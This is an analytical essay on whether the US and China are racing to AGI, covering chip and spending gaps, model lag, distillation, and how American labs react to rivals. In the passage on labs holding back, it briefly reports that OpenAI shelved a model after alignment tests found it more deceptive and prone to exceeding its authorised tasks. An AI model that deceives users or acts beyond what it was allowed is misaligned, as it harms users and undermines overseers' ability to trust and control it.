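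On May 21, Trump called off the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who had left his White House post two months earlier, phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice, slow American companies and let China take the lead.

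Reports conflict about whether Musk and Zuckerberg, who both head AI companies, also helped to stop the order. The Washington Post reported that they had called Trump to persuade him to drop it, and Kahn repeated this. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reported their denials. Musk called the report false, and Meta said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after Trump dropped the order. Trump gave China as his reason in public, and the evidence about Sacks is fairly good.

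China may not have been Trump's real reason, either. One source told reporters that he "just hates regulation". In a June 2026 Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, one speaker described American race talk as partly an after-the-fact rationalisation, but accepted that some people on both sides sincerely believe in a race.

The opponents won little. Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that it shortened the early access period from 90 days to 30; companies had reportedly wanted 14.

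Ninety days could still have mattered commercially. Sacks had estimated in 2025 that China was three to six months behind, so a full review could have used up half or more of America's lead in released products. But a lab can train its next model while officials test the last one, so the review would have slowed it much less in a race to superintelligence. Holding a model back also keeps it away from foreign companies that want to distil it. The China argument against the order was therefore much stronger as a point about market share than about who builds the most powerful AI first.

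### OpenAI's "AGI Manhattan Project"

OpenAI was reportedly using the Chinese threat to seek government money long before it released ChatGPT. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, recounts that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. One official concluded that the claim was a "sales pitch".

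The story comes from a single New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, two experienced reporters, who discuss their 16,000-word article in a Lawfare podcast (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*). Kanchwala and Transformer repeat the New Yorker's account without independently confirming it, and neither names the official. The report is credible, but it does not establish what Altman believed. China had published its national AI plan that year, and he may have passed on an exaggerated rumour in good faith. If the agencies were right, though, the most specific early claim of a Chinese race to AGI was false, and Altman made it while asking for money to compete in that race.

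The same article describes a plan by Greg Brockman to play world powers, including China and Russia, against one another. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director and later co-founded Anthropic, said the aim was to create "a prisoner's dilemma" in which every country would need to fund OpenAI. The scores for racing and holding back follow the same logic, but here a company hoped to create the dilemma and be paid by the countries in it. One junior researcher remembered thinking the plan was insane. OpenAI's leaders dropped it after several employees talked about quitting.

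### Aschenbrenner's essay and fund

The most influential defence of the race framing by someone who has worked at an AI lab is probably *Situational Awareness*, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He extended past trends in compute and in the efficiency of training methods, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He argued that millions of copies of such a system could then do AI research, and might fit a decade of progress into a year or less. He thought the resulting superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise this, and believed that "the free world's very survival" was at stake.

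He worried that China could catch up suddenly, by stealing models from poorly protected American labs and by building power plants and data centers faster. He wanted much tighter security, a trillion-dollar American build-out of compute and electricity, and eventually a government-led project. He did not argue that China was already in the lead or running a crash programme, so his case depends on a forecast of how Beijing will behave once it believes in AGI. Two years later, China's published plans still did not show the shift he expected, though he might reply that it will come late and fast.

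Shortly after publishing the essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, which invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. It had grown to over $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. The fund gives him a financial reason to keep recommending the build-out, because it profits if American companies spend heavily on AI, whether or not China is racing them.

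The timing counts somewhat in Aschenbrenner's favour. He says that while at OpenAI he wrote an internal memo warning that its security was too weak to stop Chinese espionage, and that this contributed to his dismissal in April 2024. If his account is true, he held at least part of his view when it hurt his career, before there was a fund to profit from it.

### Belief and interest

An AI company that benefits from its stated view of China may still hold that view sincerely, and may even have chosen its business because of it. Its sincerity is easier to judge when acting on that view would hurt its interests.

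Anthropic has the best record on this test. By its own account in February 2026, it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The ban also benefits Anthropic by making it harder for rivals to distil its models, but a company that only pretended to worry about China could have kept those customers. OpenAI asked the government to prohibit China from using American AI systems at all, but it had less revenue to lose because it did not offer ChatGPT there.

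Zuckerberg's actions fit his words less well. He wants to slow Chinese labs, yet he publishes models they can download and defends a practice they could use to copy other models. These actions make sense if his main aim is for American open models to be the most widely used, but they are harder to reconcile with a belief that a two-month lead could decide who controls superintelligence. Much of his essay is about his American rivals, which he accuses of building AI for companies and governments rather than for individuals.

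Nvidia's public statements have always matched its financial interests, so its behaviour is almost no evidence of what Huang really thinks, and his argument has to be judged on its merits.

Some lab employees have objected to the framing. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who shares his name with Tencent's chief AI scientist, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025. He wrote that Anthropic's hostile statements about China, which it had called an "adversarial nation", were a large part of his reason for leaving. He also wrote that he thought most of his former colleagues disagreed with the statements. Outsiders cannot easily check that, since employees who disagree with their company's policy have good reasons to keep quiet.

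## Do spending, chips and model quality look like a two-country race?

The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, which looks like evidence of a close race. But Chinese companies have a small fraction of America's AI chips and spend far less on new ones. The difference in spending suggests that only the United States is trying hard, or that only the United States is able to.

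### Measuring the lag

Most estimates of the gap compare closed American models with open-weight ones, because most of China's leading models are open-weight. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the leading one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind. The calculation has three steps:

1. Look up Kimi's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. It is 337.
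2. Find the first day on which a closed model that the public could use had scored at least as high. Claude Fable 5.1 did so on September 1, 2026.
3. Count the days until the open-weight model came out. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, so the lag at release was 64 days.

By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed, because the count continues until a better open-weight model appears. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, so if Moonshot had matched that model on December 3, the lag would have dropped to 24 days. The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot had offered paid access to Kimi K3.1 Pro since October 23, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), and counting to that day gives 52 days.

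Other measures put China further behind, partly because they test different things. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity. The top open-weight model in that comparison was Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro a few weeks later. Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months on general ability in the first part of 2026.

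A model can lag further behind on long tasks than on short ones. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had released in June. On short hacking tasks, the model did about as well as a closed model from February, a lag of four months. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched a closed model from the previous November, a lag of seven months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. If the same pattern holds outside cybersecurity, an index made up mostly of short tasks will make Chinese models look closer than they are at long, independent work, which matters more for automating AI research.

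Developers can also prepare for a test they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot look up. The choice of benchmark can even change whether the gap appears to be growing or shrinking. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, but by Raschka's measure R1 was 130 days behind at release, further behind than either of Moonshot's two flagship models of 2026.

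Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had used Fable 5.1 internally for two months before releasing it, and Moonshot had finished Kimi only a week before publishing it, the real lag would have been nearly four months instead of two. This matters most in the threshold contest, because a lab that uses AI to speed up its research can use its best internal model even if it never sells it.

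Three months is a fair estimate of China's lag for products on sale, but six months or more is probably closer for long and difficult tasks. Dan Wang estimates six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Any of these figures would make China a close follower. But the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays constant, because models may improve more in three months of 2026 than they did in three months of 2024.

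### Money, chips and electricity

The American advantage in resources varies widely depending on the measure. The table gives some compute figures in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| | United States | China | US advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, 2026 | $650 billion (four companies) | About $18 billion (Alibaba's yearly average) | 37 times |
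| New AI chip output | Nvidia | Huawei | About 25 times |
| A very large AI data center | About 1.1 million H100-equivalents (Colossus 2) | 81,000 H100-equivalents (Horinger) | 14 times |
| Share of world AI compute installed since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | 7 times |
| Data center electricity, 2024 | 184–231 terawatt-hours | 140 terawatt-hours | 1.3 to 1.7 times |

The American spending figure comes from Kyle Chan's Brookings article *China is running multiple AI races* and covers the 2026 AI plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Brookings elsewhere puts Alibaba's plan at over $53 billion across three years. Comparing four American companies with one Chinese company understates China's investment, since Tencent, ByteDance and the state also invest in AI.

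A more generous estimate for China still leaves a large gap. If Tencent and ByteDance each spend twice as much as Alibaba, and all of the Bank of China's pledge to the AI industry pays for data centers, the Chinese total is $116 billion a year: about $18 billion from Alibaba, $35 billion each from Tencent and ByteDance, and $28 billion from the bank. The four American companies would still be spending 5.6 times as much. This assumes that Alibaba spreads its spending evenly over the three years. It leaves out other Chinese investors, such as local governments, and other American ones, such as OpenAI and SpaceX. It also doesn't account for American money that pays for data centers in other countries.

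Compute is a better guide than money to what a lab can train. The shares in the table, from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, give a US-to-China ratio of about seven (72 to 10). These shares count chips by location, so China's excludes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad through the cloud. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes rented and smuggled chips and estimates China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Even the top of that range is less than a quarter of the 20 million that ChinaTalk cites for the world.

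The biggest American sites are also much larger than the biggest Chinese ones. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to study Huawei's complex in Inner Mongolia. They used the number and size of the cooling units to work out how much heat the buildings could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could use. Using this and estimates of Huawei's sales, they estimated that the complex held about 105,000 working Ascend 910C chips, each roughly three quarters as powerful as an H100, and a few thousand older chips. Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips are each about 2.5 times as powerful as an H100.

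They searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. The method is rough, and their estimates for Horinger range from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the true ratio could be from about 8 to 31. Even so, they expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

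Huawei cannot close the gap quickly, because it makes fewer chips than Nvidia and each one is weaker. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the two disadvantages to get the factor of 25. The paper forecasts that Huawei will improve a lot by 2030 but not catch up, because export controls limit its most important ways of expanding.

The electricity figures, from ARI's *The Weakest Link*, cover all data centers, including those that store photographs or process payments. They show that China already powers a data center industry not much smaller than America's. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that China adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. With so much spare power, China can use less efficient chips in larger numbers, but it has to make or buy them first.

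### Getting more from each chip

Chinese labs have become very good at saving compute. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some parts of the network process each piece of text, so a very large model can run with roughly as much compute as a much smaller one.

DeepSeek's V3.2 also uses sparse attention, which compares each new token, or piece of text, with only selected earlier ones. In a 100,000-token document, ordinary attention compares about 5 billion pairs of tokens. Limiting each new token to 2,000 earlier ones reduces that to about 200 million, though selecting them also takes some computation. Chan writes that V3.2 nearly matched GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute.

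Quantization saves memory by storing a model's parameters less precisely. A model with a trillion parameters takes about two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter but half a terabyte at 4 bits, so it fits on fewer chips. Moonshot builds quantization into training, so its model works at 4 bits from the start.

American labs can copy these techniques because Chinese labs usually publish detailed papers with their models. Graylin recounts that the American company Cursor announced its own coding model, which turned out to be an adapted version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If a new method doubles what every lab gets from its chips, the side with seven times the compute keeps its sevenfold advantage. Efficiency therefore cannot fully explain why Chinese models are so close to American ones. This is probably partly because extra compute brings diminishing returns, and because a follower can skip experiments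 that the leader has already shown don't work.

The savings do not always reach customers. Graylin wrote in 2026 that Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to use as American ones. In October, according to Willison, Moonshot charged the same for its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol, and half as much as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot's best model was no longer dramatically cheap, though the company may have been able to charge more because the model was better.

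### How much is distillation?

American companies offer a less flattering explanation, that Chinese labs learn from American models without permission. In distillation, a lab sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This spares the lab the expense of finding good answers itself. Distillation could be especially valuable in China, since Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors that his company was short of high-quality labelled data.

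Anthropic has reported large-scale "distillation attacks" by three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar reports, and in September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies of distillation. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further, finding that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

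The companies are well placed to detect copying, because they can see which accounts send suspicious numbers of questions. They are much less able to judge how much the copying helps a Chinese lab, because they cannot see what the lab does afterwards. They also compete with the labs they accuse, and Anthropic wants Washington to disrupt distillation as part of a plan for a commanding American lead by 2028.

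Moonshot has replied that Kimi K3 improved mainly through original work on its architecture. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), an opinion column, reports this reply and lists four of the innovations, including a new form of attention and a new mixture-of-experts design. This answers a charge of simple copying, but a lab can design its own architecture and still train the model partly on the outputs of someone else's model.

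The columnist's stronger argument is that Moonshot's lag shrank after American labs tightened their defences against distillation. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3. Before that release, from late July to October 2026, Chinese labs had released only fast, cheap versions of their models, and many people took the lack of flagships as proof that the labs could not advance without distillation. Moonshot may have collected what it needed earlier or found a way around the defences, so a single model does not settle whether they can.

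Graylin argues that all labs distil from one another, and that a country producing more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers does not need to steal its progress. The papers show that Chinese researchers are capable, but not that they refrain from copying. Video generation is better evidence, because he writes that models from Kuaishou and ByteDance significantly outperformed those of OpenAI and Google, and a lab is unlikely to get a better model mainly by imitating worse ones.

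Chan's conclusion that distillation is probably only a partial factor seems right, until someone shows how much of a leading Chinese model's training data came from American models. But a short lag does not show that a lab that relies on distillation could lead, because it would have to slow down if the leader stopped or kept its best models private.

### Choice or constraint?

Chan thinks the small Chinese budgets reflect "a fundamentally different bet". He says American companies are betting on AGI, while Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and "physical integration", meaning AI in devices, vehicles and robots. He asks whether the United States is running the right race.

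He has good evidence that Chinese companies are doing well on adoption. Their models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that America's own cloud services help those models spread. In the physical world, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant can operate apps by itself, Chinese robotaxis are spreading to foreign cities, and several companies plan to make humanoid robots by the thousand.

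But doing well in these areas does not show that the companies prefer them to building bigger models. Chan himself says the approach is "partly driven by necessity", because export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible to match American compute. If Chinese companies could buy all the chips they wanted, their spending might look much more like that of American labs.

Some of their behaviour suggests that they would. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference could have other causes, but if it reflects smuggling, somebody in China was willing to break American law and pay extra for compute. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and both Liang and Lin Junyang have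 named chips as a main obstacle, which suggests that they did not freely choose to manage with less.

When Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, Beijing limited imports to protect its domestic chip industry and made companies seek approval to buy the chips. The think tank IFP estimated that the new US rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, which would have given Chinese labs about four times as much compute as China's own factories could produce that year. Graylin wrote some months later that, judging by remarks from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s in China.

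So the shortage of compute is mostly a constraint on Chinese companies, but their government partly chose it. A government that expected AGI to settle the balance of power within two or three years would probably have accepted Nvidia's chips and built its own chip industry later. Beijing gave up compute in the short term to make China less dependent on Nvidia, which makes more sense if it expects a long contest. It may also have feared that Washington would cut off the supply again once Chinese labs relied on it.

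Of Chan's three areas, efficiency looks most like a response to constraint, since the techniques save the resources that Chinese labs lack. Physical AI looks more like a choice. China accounts for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots, according to Graylin, and its manufacturers would have good reason to put AI into their products even if chips were plentiful.

Observers disagree about why Chinese companies release open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee calls the releases a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Graylin sees them as separate commercial decisions, with Alibaba trying to attract cloud customers, DeepSeek to recruit researchers and MiniMax to win over developers. A shortage of chips may also encourage these releases, since a company that cannot serve millions of foreign users loses less by letting others run its models.

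More chips would not remove every constraint, because Chinese companies also have less money than American ones, but their spending would show their priorities. If Beijing approved large purchases of H200s, companies that had been held back by a lack of chips would spend more and train bigger models, while companies that had chosen to focus on adoption would use most of the new chips to serve customers. Chinese companies already rent chips abroad, where Beijing's import limits do not apply, so their use of those chips offers an earlier test. If Chinese labs use them mainly to train larger models, they are probably already competing with American labs for the frontier as hard as their resources allow.

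## Which rivals do AI companies respond to?

Chinese labs could compete for the frontier as hard as their resources allow and still have little influence on American labs. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who in 2018 helped distinguish the narrative of a race from an actual race, wrote in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues that the existing race to AGI is between "predominantly US-headquartered companies". In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one, because a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win.

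Ó hÉigeartaigh finds it plausible that AI could one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, but he rejects the claim that China has entered a contest for such a lead. The stronger versions of that claim come almost entirely from people in the West.

Kristy Loke, an independent researcher who studies Chinese AI policy, agrees with him. The announcement of her talk *How does China actually view AGI development* places the AGI race "within Silicon Valley" and presents China as responding to it. She and Ó hÉigeartaigh made the case together in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, September 2025), but most of that essay is about Beijing's goals, and it gives few examples of American labs reacting to each other.

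In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two races, one between about five companies and another between the two superpowers, with almost no regulation of either. He compares the companies to the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*, fighting over a new market. He thinks they would have less need to be so ruthless if the governments competed less. His evidence for the superpower race is mostly military, such as Washington's stated goal of AI dominance and the fear that American systems like Mythos probably cause in Beijing. But even if Beijing fears an American lead, it may not be trying to reach AGI first.

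In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think anyone was in a race to AGI yet, though they observed that most AI industry leaders were calling for one.

If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right, American labs should change their plans much more in response to each other's moves than to Chinese releases, whereas Ferguson's view implies that both should affect their plans.

### Eight decisions

| When | Decision | Rival's recent move | Rival the company named | What else could explain it |
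|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Altman, Musk and others found OpenAI | Google had bought DeepMind | Google and DeepMind, in private | Fear of unsafe AI in general |
| January 2025 | OpenAI promises to bring releases forward | DeepSeek released R1 | DeepSeek | OpenAI already had a model due that month |
| Mid-2025 | Meta recruits for a superintelligence lab | Several labs had overtaken Meta | No single rival | Meta's own model had disappointed |
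| December 2025 | OpenAI declares a "code red" | Google released Gemini 3 | Google | Slowing user growth and a need for revenue |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | No single move | "Competitors" | Problems with the old policy, and a lack of regulation |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 | None | The model did badly in alignment tests |
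| October–November 2026 | Google releases four models in seven weeks | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 | None, in crediting its own AI tools | Faster development |
| November 2026 | Musk compares Grok with Claude | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the day before | Anthropic | Promotion of the next Grok |

DeepSeek is the only Chinese company in the table. That supports Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's argument, but eight well-known cases are not a representative sample. Most of what outsiders know about such decisions comes from leaks, lawsuits and interviews with American executives.

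### OpenAI against DeepMind

The rivalry among American labs is older than the fear of Chinese AGI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the email, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, the start-up programme he ran. OpenAI launched that December.

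Google had bought DeepMind the year before OpenAI launched, and the two labs wanted to hire the same people. Fortune (2023) recounts how Musk and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, competed to recruit the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who joined OpenAI. Emails reported by Business Insider show that just before the launch, OpenAI's founders also worried that DeepMind would try to win over their new staff.

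Musk kept worrying about DeepMind after the launch. In February 2016 he guessed that its chance of succeeding would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years, and he told his colleagues that it was better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. In another email that year, quoted in Tom's Hardware, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis.

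OpenAI also compared its computing power with Google's. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, another of the company's AI teams, had about 100,000 graphics chips, while OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, and hoped that a new kind of chip would bring OpenAI almost level with Google.

Nine days later, Musk forwarded a news article about Beijing's new AI plan, warned that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and called this "maybe another reason to change course". But the founders had already discussed giving up OpenAI's nonprofit structure on July 13, so the Chinese plan at most strengthened the case for a change they were considering. Musk was worried that China would steal OpenAI's work, rather than that a Chinese lab might develop the technology first.

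OpenAI (2024) published many of these emails, with some passages blacked out, to defend itself against a lawsuit by Musk, so they are not a neutral selection. The founding is also weak evidence of whom OpenAI responds to today, because in 2015 China had not yet published its national AI plan and DeepMind was the obvious lab to worry about.

### The code red over Gemini 3

OpenAI also reacted to an American rival after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and put it into its search engine on the first day. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he wanted more resources for ChatGPT and promised a model that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

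That model, GPT-5.2, came out on December 11. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that OpenAI had worked on it for many months and that outside customers had been testing it for several weeks. The code red therefore cannot have been the reason OpenAI built it. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but did not explain its timing.

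The projects that Altman postponed to improve ChatGPT suggest that he was worried about losing its users to Gemini. They included advertising and autonomous AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Agents may eventually do AI research, so a company hurrying to reach AGI would have little reason to put them off. The code red is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI and Google are rivals, but mostly for customers.

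In *Sam Altman says he's '0%' excited to be CEO* (Rogelberg 2025), Altman says he expects one or two code reds a year "for a long time" and that many other companies will do great too. He does not sound as if he expects one winner to take everything, though he may have been trying to make the code reds seem routine because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. In the same interview, he said OpenAI had declared an earlier code red in 2025 over DeepSeek.

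### Researchers and release dates

In the summer of 2025, American labs competed for researchers as well as customers. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence lab. Altman said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, a figure a Meta executive called exaggerated. By December, according to Goldman, dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had left for Meta or for Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati.

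Six months after his newspaper ad about the AI war with China, Wang was running a Meta lab that hired much of its staff from American competitors, since they employed many of the best researchers. China may also have influenced Meta's decision. The Information reported in January 2025 that Meta had set up "war rooms" to study DeepSeek's methods. Meta's next model, Llama 4, disappointed many developers that April. Meta was then behind both its American rivals and DeepSeek, whose models were also free to download.

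The pace of releases in autumn 2026 is harder to interpret. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, its fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing company Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 nine days earlier. Neon matched Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task, which would help Google win customers from Anthropic. But Google must have started work on Neon well before Fable 5.2 came out.

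Google also attributed its faster Gemini releases to AI's help in building new models. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, called this help a major factor in recent gains. In October the lab had reported no significant speed-up from using AI. If AI now does more of the work, Google might release models this quickly even without a rival.

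Musk was more explicit about his rival. On November 10, 2026, the day after Fable 5.2 came out, he admitted that xAI's unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. According to *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (International Business Times UK, 2026), he expected Grok 5 to pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. This shows that he measures xAI against Anthropic, but not that Anthropic influenced xAI's decisions. He may also have wanted to draw attention to Grok 5.

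### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is the most important case for safety, because the company cited competition as a reason for giving up a limit on itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

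The third version, which Anthropic (2026) announced on February 24, dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and regular risk reports, some with outside review. It also has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remains in *Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under that condition, whether Anthropic slows down depends partly on how close its rivals are.

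Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor repeats an executive's remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation when it dropped the promise in February. Anthropic did not say which competitors it meant. Three months later, its essay on AI leadership in 2028 named the Chinese Communist Party as the rival democracies must stay ahead of. The argument for dropping the promise applies to careless developers in any country, but Anthropic's closest competitors then were American.

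The closest competitor matters most to a lab deciding whether to pause. Suppose a lab is one month ahead of another American lab and four months ahead of the best Chinese one. If it pauses for two months while the others continue at the same speed, only the other American lab overtakes it. Even if the lab's managers feared China far more, their American rival would still be their main reason not to pause. If all the American labs agreed to pause for six months, the Chinese lab would become the obstacle, because it would take the lead during the pause.

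Regulation would therefore solve only part of the problem that Anthropic described. An American law could bind OpenAI, Google and xAI, removing the most immediate pressure, but it could not stop a Chinese lab from training a model in China. A deal between the superpowers, which Ferguson hopes would calm the companies, probably wouldn't end the competition between OpenAI and Google, which began before anyone at either company had much reason to worry about China. But Ferguson also proposes a separate binding agreement between the companies.

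Anthropic had other reasons for the change. The old policy worked as an all-or-nothing trigger, and a board member argued that the company should not bind itself in advance. The industry had also failed to reach the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns against. The organisers cited the February policy change. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. Some of them presumably objected more to Anthropic's warnings than to its speed.

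### When a lab holds back

AI companies sometimes hold back a model despite competition. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September, even though Anthropic, a strong rival, had released Claude Fable 5.1 that month. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) also reports that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

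The sacrifice was real but fairly small. OpenAI was selling another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in October, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It did not say that it had stopped research in the meantime. It also had a commercial reason to delay, since a model that deceives its users is hard to sell to businesses. The episode shows that OpenAI would accept a delay of weeks for safety, which is more than some critics would expect, but a delay of a year would be a much harder test.

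Ferguson thinks a company can even attack its rivals by restricting access to a model. When Anthropic restricted its hacking model Mythos in spring 2026, it gave access to more than 50 large organisations so that they could repair their software, in a project called Glasswing. He calls the project a threat to Anthropic's rivals because it showed the most important users of AI how powerful the model was. OpenAI was not included and soon offered its own GPT-5.5 first to "critical cyber defenders". But Google was included, and Anthropic would probably not have given a rival early access to its best model if it were mainly trying to intimidate its rivals.

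### DeepSeek's R1

The best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke is the American reaction to R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. Anyone could download it, and DeepSeek published a paper explaining how it worked. The company charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1. A week after the release, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI would need fewer chips than they had thought.

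OpenAI responded openly to R1. Altman called it impressive, welcomed the new competitor and wrote that "we will pull up some releases". On January 31 OpenAI released o3-mini, which gave free users a reasoning model for the first time. It cost $4.40 per million output tokens, about a fourteenth of o1's price and twice R1's. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December and scheduled it for the end of January, so it did not build the model because of R1 and probably did not time the release around it. But R1 may well have affected the terms on which OpenAI offered o3-mini.

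R1 also changed American views on open models. On the day OpenAI released o3-mini, Altman told Reddit users that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing its approach was not the top priority. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke acknowledge in The Wire China that Chinese open models had already changed American companies' decisions, including OpenAI's.

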